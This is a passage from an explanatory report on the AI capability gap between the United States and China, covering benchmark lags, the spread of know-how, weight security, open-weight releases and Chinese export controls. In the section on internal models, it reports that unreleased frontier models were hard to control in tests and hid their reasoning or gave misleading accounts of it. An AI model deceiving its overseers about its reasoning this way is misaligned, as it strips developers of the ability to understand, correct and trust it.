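The same post argues that Kimi K3 had not caught up, and gives two reasons to distrust the flattering results. First, Moonshot chose its own benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, but they included no hacking tests, no tests with very long texts and little serious mathematics. Second, the Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems and ignores how difficult each benchmark is, so it measures everyday usefulness more than general ability.

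On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 scores between GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March), so its lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The projected lag behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April, was longer. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161. If Chinese models kept to their trend, they would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview. On Moonshot's own trend, the lag would be a little under nine months. The forecast may slightly overstate the lag, since it used a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which Epoch later revised to 157.3.

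Much of this dispute is about what "caught up" means. In July 2026, a company could build a website as well with Moonshot's Kimi K3 as with an American model, but a government worried about attacks on its networks had good reason to think the United States was still well ahead. Kimi K3 did best on tasks where results are easy to see and users reward them, and a follower has the most reason to concentrate its training on those tasks. Epoch's estimate of a five-month gap in general ability is more believable than "a matter of weeks" because it draws on many more kinds of task.

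### After July

Models from other Chinese developers soon came close to Kimi K3. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro, both released in August, score 156.4 and 155.2 on Epoch's index.

The frontier then jumped when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch scored it at 174 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it a week later. Epoch's earlier trend line had put the frontier at about 168 for that week, and 174 was at the very top of the range Epoch had considered 90% likely.

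Kimi K3's 157.3 is the highest Chinese score in Epoch's data up to mid-August. Newer models, such as MiniMax-M4 and GLM-5.4, may have scored higher. If no Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3 by 9 November, the gap would have been almost 17 points and the lag eight to nine months. If Chinese models had instead kept gaining 12 points a year, as they did between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3, the best would have scored about 161, leaving a gap of 13 points and a lag of six to seven months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also puts the lag at up to nine months.

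The forward-looking gap can be estimated in the same rough way. If Chinese models improve by 12 points a year from Kimi K3, one would reach 174 in December 2027, 13 months after Fable 5.2. At the faster pace of about 16 points a year that they kept up between November 2025 and July 2026, one would get there in July 2027, a little over eight months after Fable 5.2. Both estimates assume that Chinese progress continues at a constant pace, but its pace has often changed.

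Artificial Analysis's ranking, which includes the newer Chinese models, also shows the gap widening. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places on 8 December. MiniMax-M4, the highest-ranked Chinese model, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Fable 5.2. In January, the gap was 4 points.

That comparison is not quite fair, because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime. Unpublished questions now make up 60% of the weight and complex agent tasks 55% (the two overlap), and Chinese models tend to do worse on both. But in a little over a month after that, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. The change of tests cannot easily explain that. In July, scaling01 had taken the same ranking as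 a sign that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027.

The Chinese models had lost much of their price advantage too. According to Huxiu, GLM-5.4 scored 42 at an average cost of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01.

### Unreleased models

Outsiders can usually test only the models that developers give them access to, and American developers withhold some of their best models for commercial reasons or because they consider them dangerous. Epoch warns that its figures may therefore understate the gap.

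Unreleased models distort some measures more than others. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, when the best public score was 156.2. If their version already scored 161, the real frontier was almost 5 points above the public one, or about four months ahead at the usual pace of progress.

Kimi K3's lag would hardly change, though. An American model would have passed its score of 157.3 on 24 February instead of 5 March, which adds nine days. The lag depends on when the leader passed the follower's level, so a hidden model far above that level makes little difference. The distance between them would grow by the full 5 points, and the forward-looking gap would grow with it.

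Chinese developers also have unreleased models, so comparing public models understates the true lag only if American developers hold theirs back for longer. scaling01 thinks they do, and that their more thorough safety testing alone could add a month to the gap.

### What a public good would look like

If AI capability were a pure public good, the lag would stay close to zero. Epoch's estimates of the lag never fell below four months between 2023 and 2025, and Kimi K3 was more than a month behind even on the index most favorable to it.

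A follower with free access to everything the leader knew would also be about as good as the leader at everything. Kimi K3 was ahead in web design, but it scored less than half as much as the best American models in advanced mathematics and could not write a single full browser exploit. Such a follower would also jump whenever the leader did, so no gap would open up, but a jump by the leader did open one up in November 2026.

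On the other hand, if American developers could keep everything they learned to themselves, we would have no particular reason to expect Chinese models to stay within a year of American ones for so long. By July 2026, Chinese models had passed every American score up to that of GPT-5.3 Codex. We can't tell from the lag alone how much of their progress came from distillation or other copying, but if AI capability is what Romer called a partially excludable good, we would expect a lasting lag of several months.

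China also has many developers close behind the frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that this matters more than whether one of them ever takes first place, because China does not depend on any single company. He counts dozens of companies with competitive models, including a food-delivery firm. Epoch's summer 2026 scores are consistent with his argument, since Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are only about two points apart.

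But several American companies were in the same position. In August, only OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in Epoch's data. xAI's Grok 4.6 had 156.2 points, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had 155.2, and no Google model had scored higher than Kimi K3. Google, Meta and xAI were no closer to the frontier than Moonshot, even though they can buy all the chips they can pay for and hire from the same pool of researchers as the two leaders. The gap between the United States and China that summer was the lead that OpenAI and Anthropic had over all other companies, including American ones.

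## Can know-how and weights be kept secret?

American developers can keep weights secret much more easily than know-how. A closed model's weights form one very large file, and few people need to read it. Know-how is spread across papers, code, chat messages and the memories of thousands of employees, who can take what they remember with them if they resign.

### How know-how leaves a laboratory

The most important idea behind modern language models was never secret. In 2017, eight researchers at Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network that nearly all of these models use. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. All eight researchers eventually left Google, most to found their own companies.

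Developers have become more guarded since then. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, training data or computing, citing competition and safety. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. The leading Chinese developers still publish detailed technical reports, which American researchers also read.

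Researchers also take know-how with them when they change jobs. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. In 2025, Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. A former employer can sue over stolen documents, but researchers will still remember which experiments failed. People also move in the other direction. Schneider and Mittelsteadt point out in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, started in the field at a Chinese company's laboratory in California.

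Governments that try to stop know-how from leaking can make the leak worse. In the 1950s, the United States suspected the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of communism, held him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the country's missile programme.

A laboratory can also learn a lot just from the news that something works, which no company can hide while selling a product that uses it. Suppose an experiment costs $50 million and would be worth $300 million if it succeeded. A laboratory that gives it a 10% chance should not run it, because the average return is only $30 million. If a rival then announces a success, the laboratory might raise its estimate to 60%, which makes the average return $180 million. It would still have to find the method, but the search would now be worth paying for.

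### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The model solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, while the older GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI did not publish its method. It also hid from users the full reasoning that the model wrote before each answer, partly so that competitors could not use it.

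But competitors could learn the general approach from the announcement. OpenAI said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards, and that accuracy kept rising with more training and more time to think.

DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1, it released R1 with the weights and a paper on the method. R1 solved 79.8% of the same AIME problems, about the same as the finished version of o1.

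The core of the method is simple. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and a program checks the final answers. Each attempt i earns a reward r, and the algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage of i = (r_i − mean of r) / standard deviation of r.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the reasoning in the right attempts more likely and that in the wrong ones less likely, without anyone having to show the model how to reason. An experimental version that DeepSeek trained only in this way improved from 15.6% to 71% on the AIME. The paper also described two more complicated approaches that had failed, so its readers could avoid trying them.

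DeepSeek already had some of the know-how when it heard about o1, because it had published this algorithm seven months earlier, in February 2024. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. But OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, so independent discovery may not be the whole explanation.

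Within a week of DeepSeek publishing the method, a group at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a small model for about $30 of computing.

Four months understates OpenAI's head start. In November 2023, 14 months before R1, the press reported on an OpenAI reasoning project called Q*. By the time R1 matched o1, OpenAI had announced o3, a much better successor.

### Tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity

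A published method doesn't always let others repeat the work. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using only the published descriptions. Everyone who got one working had been in personal contact with someone who already had a working laser.

Large training runs involve a lot of tacit knowledge of this kind. Meta tried to write some of it down in 2022, when it published the logbook of a two-month run. Hardware failures forced at least 35 restarts, and engineers had to change the settings by hand when training became unstable. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which has almost four times as many weights as Meta's, without ever going back to an earlier saved copy. Its engineers had evidently learned how to keep a large run stable, whether from reading,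 new colleagues or their own failures.

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term "absorptive capacity" in 1990 for a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. This ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, so research makes other people's ideas easier to use as well as producing new ones. In the Nelson-Phelps model, a country with more absorptive capacity has a higher Φ. DeepSeek's work on reinforcement learning before o1 is an example, because it allowed the company to act on a vague announcement.

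China has a great deal of this capacity. The think tank MacroPolo found that 47% of researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with 18% in the United States, although many of the Chinese graduates then worked in America. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers had only ever studied and worked in China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore hire people with experience of large training runs from other companies in China, and American visa rules or hiring bans do not affect such hiring.

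Laboratories with fewer chips are at a disadvantage because they run fewer big experiments, and people learn what goes wrong in such experiments by running them.

### Research ties between the two countries

Two studies from 2026 measure how much American and Chinese researchers draw on each other's work. For *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to identify the AI patents among 7.7 million American and 5.4 million Chinese patents. In 2020, China overtook the United States in the number of AI patents granted per year. In 2023, China granted 183,302 and the United States 48,197.

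These totals say little about who is learning from whom, so Fang and colleagues also compare citations. For Chinese patents, they calculate

p = (citations to US patents / number of US patents) / (citations to Chinese patents / number of Chinese patents).

Suppose Chinese patents cite a stock of 1 million American patents 2,000 times and a stock of 4 million Chinese patents 4,000 times. The average American patent then gets twice as many of these citations as the average Chinese one, so p is 2. Dividing by the number of patents matters because China's stock has grown fast.

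On this measure, inventors in both countries have come to rely more on each other since 2005, but not equally. Chinese AI patents draw more on American patents than Chinese patents in other fields do, while American AI patents draw less on Chinese patents than American patents in other fields do. The imbalance is largest in algorithms and data and smaller in hardware.

In the same study, private Chinese companies cite patents from universities, research institutes and state-owned firms slightly more than they cite other private companies (0.53 to 0.47, on a measure where the two add up to 1). This is some evidence that an idea that reaches a Chinese university has a good chance of reaching Chinese companies too. The paper contrasts this with an American "ivory tower", but in its data American companies also cite research institutions a lot (0.475).

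Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, seem to find the opposite trend. They compared the links between each pair of countries in almost 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 with what chance would produce, given how much each country collaborates and cites overall. American and Chinese researchers wrote more papers together and cited each other more often over time, but both figures fell increasingly short of the expected level. From 2017 to 2021, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but they did not have unusually strong ties with each other.

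The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Fang and colleagues ask whether the average foreign patent gets more attention relative to a domestic one, while Gallo and colleagues ask whether two large research systems are as close as their size would predict. For copying, the absolute flow matters more than how it compares with the expected flow, and the absolute flow grew in both studies. France, Japan, Canada and several other countries also moved closer to both the US and China, so an American idea can reach China through a third country.

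The papers end in 2021 and the patents in 2023, so neither study covers the period that matters most, after reasoning models appeared. Both also count only what researchers chose to publish. An inventor has to describe an invention publicly to patent it, so a company that wants to keep a training method secret won't apply for a patent.

### Guarding know-how

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines what it would take to keep such methods secret. Secrecy could be valuable because better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a laboratory that missed the last year of improvements would need about 2.8 times as much computing as one that had them. But researchers published most of those improvements,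 so this figure is an upper limit on what any one company could gain by keeping its methods secret.

The report lists 44 ways for know-how to get out. Experts consulted for it considered human weaknesses a serious risk whatever the attacker's skill. An employee may say too much at a conference or a party. The main defence is to divide the work so that few people know the whole method.

The two highest of the report's five levels of protection are very intrusive. Staff would work in isolated, shielded rooms, pass government-style background checks and accept limits on their travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for know-how than for weights. They also doubt that companies could manage some of the measures without government help.

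### Guarding weights

RAND (2024) had earlier proposed five security levels for model weights, after interviewing 32 experts. It concentrated on weights because they contain the results of everything that went into the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while someone who had the weights could run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Weights are also easier to guard than other secrets, such as the design of a network, which an engineer can memorize. The weights file takes up terabytes, and most employees can do their jobs without direct access to it.

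Each level describes the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or a disloyal employee | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence service on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
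| 5 | One of the most capable states, with this theft as a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The top two levels matter most in competition with China. In 2023, Amodei said that if a state made stealing Anthropic's weights its top priority, "they would succeed."

Security has improved since then, though probably not to that point. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading American companies at about level 3. Anthropic says it has adopted a standard that should stop most attackers, but it does not promise that the standard will stop the most capable states. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends up to level 4 for future models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own computers.

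Level 5 is still a plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 people from AI companies, chip suppliers and the security services who are drafting a standard. An early version focuses on work that companies must start years ahead, such as constructing suitable buildings and buying secure hardware. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, calls for a national effort to reach that level, which suggests that Nevo does not expect companies to manage it alone.

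No government is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model, and the known breaches are less serious. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read about its technology. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. The group could use the model, which is very different from having its weights. The lack of known thefts is weak reassurance, because a competent thief would leave few traces and have no reason to announce the theft.

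### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, committed the best-documented theft of AI know-how for Chinese companies. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* (2026), he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During this time, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and began founding another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

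The documents described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights. A company with these documents would still have needed someone to manufacture the chips, much as the Soviet navy had stolen propeller designs but lacked milling machines good enough to make the propellers.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge let the theft convictions stand but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google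 Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him.

The ruling is a reason not to treat every theft by a Chinese engineer as a Chinese state operation. But if a disorganised employee could take 2,000 pages from Google over 11 months, an organised one backed by an intelligence service could presumably have done better.

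### Models that never leave the company

Developers can exclude others most completely by not releasing a model. Nobody outside can query the model, study its behaviour or train on its answers. If the developer also keeps the model secret, competitors don't learn that its approach works.

Keeping models internal may become more common, for reasons that have little to do with China. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Staff were debating whether to keep future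 frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could be a small share of the staff. But both companies' public replies fit the account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

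A withheld model can still be stolen, because its weights sit on servers and its makers know how they built it. Companies also publicize their results. When an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, competitors learned that a model could do such work, but not how to build one.

Mills describes a compromise that some people favour, in which a company keeps its best model internal and sells products that draw on it for business, science or mathematics. This would bring in revenue and give competitors much less to copy.

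### How long secrets last, and what they cost

There are too few known cases for a reliable average, but they suggest that weights stay secret for longer than know-how.

| Secret | What ended it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of Meta's first Llama model, which approved researchers could download | Someone posted them online | About a week |
| Design of GPT-4 | A newsletter published a description, which OpenAI did not confirm | Four months after release |
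| Method behind o1 | DeepSeek published a method with similar results | Four months after release |
| Weights of GPT-4 | No known theft or leak | More than three years so far |

Meta's weights leaked because it had sent them to many outsiders. GPT-4's weights have stayed secret, but their secrecy stopped mattering much in May 2024, when a Chinese developer's own model surpassed GPT-4. The list leaves out every method that OpenAI or Anthropic still keeps secret, so it probably understates how long secrets last. Schneider and Mittelsteadt predicted in 2023 that any lead in algorithms would be "fleeting at best". They were about right for the idea behind o1, but three years after their forecast Chinese models were still months behind.

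Secrecy also has drawbacks for the company that practises it. Researchers who can't talk to each other repeat each other's mistakes, and some of the best want to publish. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, argued in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection, and that openness helps to attract talent. A model that nobody outside the company can use earns nothing from customers. Outside testers also can't look for its faults, which is a serious loss if the model's reasoning is hidden from its own developers. American universities and start-ups lose access along with Chinese ones.

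The Nelson-Phelps model gives a rough idea of when secrecy is worth slowing the leader down. If the follower's absorption rate Φ and the leader's growth rate g are both 1 a year, the follower settles at half the leader's level. If secrecy halves Φ and doesn't slow the leader, the follower settles at a third of the leader's level. If secrecy halves g as well, the follower returns to half. The lag is then 16.6 months, up from 8.3 months without secrecy, but only because both sides are moving at half the speed. Secrecy therefore widens the leader's relative advantage only if it slows the follower by a larger proportion than it slows the leader.

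Protecting weights passes this test fairly easily, since most researchers don't need to read the file. The strictest measures for protecting know-how may well fail it, because they would restrict every American researcher's daily conversations to hide ideas that a laboratory like DeepSeek may already be close to finding.

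## What happens once a model's weights are published?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them for almost nothing, and the developer cannot take them back. Published weights are therefore the closest thing in AI to a pure public good. A published method is also free, but a laboratory still has to spend time and money applying it, whereas weights work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable hardware.

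A developer can switch off a closed model. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). It could do this because every question passed through servers it controlled.

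Developers cannot shut off access to a model once other people have downloaded its weights. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later because they had skipped a required safety test. People who had already downloaded the model put it back online.

Licences are the remaining means of exclusion, and they are weak abroad. Meta's licence for Llama forbade military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama into a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that it had not authorised this, but it could do little else. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright covers weights, because an algorithm, not a person, sets the numbers. If copyright does not cover them, a licence is only a contract and binds only those who agreed to it.

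### The terms of Kimi K3's release

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. It kept the promise. The 2.8 trillion weights appeared that day on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and take up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. They fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive, and a one-gigabit connection can download them in about three and a half hours. By contrast, training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs around $200 million, according to an estimate cited by Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*

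The licence on the Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets almost anyone use, copy, change and sell the model free of charge. The main conditions apply to large businesses.

| Use of Kimi K3 | Terms |
|---|---|
| Internal use by any person or company | Free |
| Selling access to the model, with total revenue of up to $20 million in any 12 months | Free |
| Commercial use by a company that sells access to models and has more revenue than that | Separate agreement with Moonshot |
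| A product with over 100 million monthly users or over $20 million in monthly revenue | Must display the name "Kimi K3" |

A year earlier, the licence for Kimi K2 had only the condition about displaying the name. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the new $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

Moonshot mostly charges for uses it can detect. A cloud company has to advertise K3 to sell it, and a large American one would be easy to sue. Moonshot would struggle to detect a bank running K3 on its own servers, and the licence lets the bank do this for free. So K3 is close to a public good for anyone who wants to study it or run it in-house, but Moonshot has tried to make it a club good for cloud companies.

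On the day of the release, seven companies offered K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If any company could host K3 without paying Moonshot, competition should push the price towards the cost of running the model. The matching prices may mean that the hosts were paying Moonshot a fee, or only that they hadn't started to undercut it yet.

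### What developers keep back

K3's licence covers the weights, configuration files, code and documentation, but not the training data. Outsiders can adapt K3 by training it further, but without the original data they cannot rebuild it from scratch or test how leaving out some of the data would change it.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* found that, in every size class, the best versions adapted by people other than the developer repeatedly matched or beat the official releases on standard tests. The advantage was largest for small models and shrank as models grew, so users of a model as large as K3 probably depend more on Moonshot for improvements than users of a small model do on its developer.

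To use K3, a user also needs engineers, a large server with AI chips, and software that gives the model a record of its earlier steps and lets it operate other programs. Kotasthane and colleagues point out that a laboratory could publish the weights of a model that reasons well while withholding the tools and training methods that let the model act on its reasoning.

### Why Chinese developers publish weights

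Economists expect private firms to supply too little of a public good because the firms cannot charge everyone who benefits. Yet Chinese developers give away models that cost millions of dollars to train. Kotasthane and colleagues list low training costs first among five explanations for this, but a developer has already paid for training by the time it decides whether to publish a model. The cost of publishing is the income the developer could have earned by keeping the model closed.

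That income may be small for a developer behind the frontier. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, said in March 2024, when its models were still closed, that publishing would very likely be irrational for a company with the leading model, and that it was "the laggards who might do that". Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 the following year.

A little-known company gets attention in return for publishing its weights. The newsletter Interconnects, whose author has visited Chinese laboratories, argues that the laboratories first published weights to gain users, publicity and feedback, especially from the San Francisco area. In August 2025, Yang said that publishing did not help improve the underlying model but could bring in customers, such as a start-up building a legal assistant on it. The wish for attention and customers explains a company's first release better than its later ones.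 In July 2026, Moonshot was already well known and had to pause new subscriptions because demand for K3 was so high, but it still published the weights.

The Chinese state also gains prestige. In the week of K3's announcement, Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai and announced a 29-country body for cooperation on AI. But Kotasthane and colleagues say there is no evidence that the state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. The government seems to have embraced a practice that companies had already chosen on their own.

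Alibaba has a more ordinary commercial motive, because free models bring customers to its cloud business. Developers who build on Qwen often rent Alibaba's servers to run what they build, and Alibaba's cloud revenue in the September 2025 quarter was 34% higher than a year earlier. People have made more than 200,000 adapted versions of Qwen, though none has to run on Alibaba's servers. Moonshot has no comparable cloud business, but its licence may be a substitute, since it lets Moonshot demand a share of what other companies earn from hosting K3.

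Free models also make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to charge high prices, which leaves them less money for research. This effect gives any single company only a weak motive to publish a model, because it would bear the whole cost while all of OpenAI's competitors share the benefit, so each would prefer that another do it. It is a more plausible reason for the Chinese government to encourage publication.

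A similar problem arises when Chinese developers learn from each other. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, compares them to a study group in which everyone builds on everyone else's releases. A developer could read the others' work without publishing its own, so the sharing must depend partly on habit, reputation or pressure from the state.

The most disputed explanation is limited computing capacity. Export controls leave Chinese developers short of advanced chips for answering users' questions, so they might publish weights to let other companies run the models. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this explanation, arguing that Chinese cloud companies have had spare capacity and that Alibaba, which has more chips than any other Chinese cloud company, also publishes the most models. Smaller companies with fewer chips have often tried to keep their models closed.

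But the number of models a company publishes is a poor test. Interconnects notes that Alibaba used to keep its largest models closed and sell access to them through its own cloud. Moonshot, which has far fewer chips, published its best model when it could not serve everyone who wanted to subscribe. A shortage of chips would produce this pattern. In July, however, Alibaba announced that it would also publish the 2.4-trillion-weight Qwen 3.8, which such a shortage does not easily explain.

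If Yang was right about laggards, Chinese developers will publish less as they approach the frontier. The stricter licence for K3 fits this prediction, but Alibaba's announcement doesn't.

### Copying in both directions

American companies and researchers use Chinese weights too. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on topics that the Chinese government censors, and published the retrained model. According to Kotasthane and colleagues, Chinese open models grew from 1.2% of use on OpenRouter in late 2024 to nearly 30% in late 2025. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch between models and compare prices, so their share among ordinary businesses is probably lower.

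*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* tracked this copying through software projects, scientific papers and patents. American and Chinese developers adopted new Chinese models at similar rates just after release, but use levelled off sooner in the United States. Chinese developers also used American open models extensively. In their papers, company researchers in each country mentioned their own country's models only somewhat more often than the other's.

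American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever mention Chinese models. The study suggests that company lawyers and compliance departments filter out politically awkward names. Timing could also explain some of the difference, because the American patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing. Most applications public by mid-2026 were therefore filed before 2025, and few Americans had heard of DeepSeek by then.

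American restrictions may even have encouraged open development in China. The same study counted "forks", copies of a software project that developers make to change it. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese language-model projects gained an extra 0.143 forks per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. This is only a correlation, and new models released around the same time could have contributed to it.

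Publishing a model's weights also spreads ideas about how to build models. K3 uses a technique called Kimi Delta Attention, which helps it handle long texts efficiently. Interconnects traces closely related designs to academic work from late 2024 and finds them in Alibaba's Qwen and in Olmo Hybrid, from the American research institute Ai2. It finds a more loosely related design in Nvidia's Nemotron. An American laboratory can therefore learn from K3's design without running the model.

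### Who controls the next version?

A user who has downloaded a model can keep it forever, but its developer can stop publishing new ones. Kotasthane and colleagues contrast Chinese models with Chinese solar panels. A panel keeps producing electricity whatever its maker does next, while an AI model needs updates and support. Developers who had built on Llama faced this problem in 2026, when Meta launched its new flagship model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights.

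The Nelson-Phelps model shows how quickly an old copy loses ground. Suppose a country relies entirely on foreign weights and its supply suddenly stops. Its absorption rate Φ drops to zero, so its level A stays where it is while the frontier T keeps growing at the rate g. After t years,

A/T = (A/T at the cut-off) × e^(−gt).

With g = 1 a year, a country at half the frontier's level would drop to 18% of the frontier's level within a year, and its lag would grow from 8.3 months to 20.3. The downloaded model would still work as well as it did on the first day, which is well enough for many office tasks but not for defending a network against attackers with newer models.

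How much power this gives the supplier depends on how soon another developer publishes an equally good model. If that takes 12 to 18 months, Kotasthane and colleagues think China could bargain with access to its models. If it takes only a few months, China would lose users without gaining influence. A user who only sends questions to a hosted model can often switch to another easily. Switching is harder for a company that has spent months adapting one model to its own data.

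Countries with no frontier developer of their own are the most exposed if developers stop publishing weights. In India, for example, some start-ups have moved to Chinese models to save money. The United States and China are much less exposed. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, American companies would lose a cheap option but would still have better closed models at home. Chinese companies already have stronger open models from their own country than from America.

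### China's draft export controls

In June and early July 2026, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. The Straits Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that officials were considering limits on both closed and more open models, though the limits might apply only to future models. The officials also discussed treating the theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Less than three weeks later, Moonshot published K3.

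The rules that the ministry proposed on 16 October were milder than those talks had suggested. They would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) gives the tests for a restricted model, which has to meet only one of them:

- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 calculations;
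- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in leading public evaluations at the time of export.

K3 is large enough to qualify, but the draft exempts technology that is already public. The ranking test would cover fewer models than it might seem to, since the best Chinese model was twelfth on Artificial Analysis's 8 December list.

Under the draft, a Chinese company could sell a restricted model's answers abroad through an app or an API without an export licence. It would need a licence to publish the weights of a new restricted model, but the ministry would grant it automatically. The controls would also cover installing a restricted model on servers abroad, with easier terms for a Chinese company's own overseas data centres. The draft would ban a few things completely, including models trained on what the government classifies as "core data".

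The ministry's announcement, 商务部 (2026), already requires companies to register before they export any technology on the draft list. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within about a week, to publish models and to license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). An account linked to state television said AI companies could carry on business "as usual", as Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. The public comment period ended on 15 November, and no final version of the list seems to have appeared by early December.

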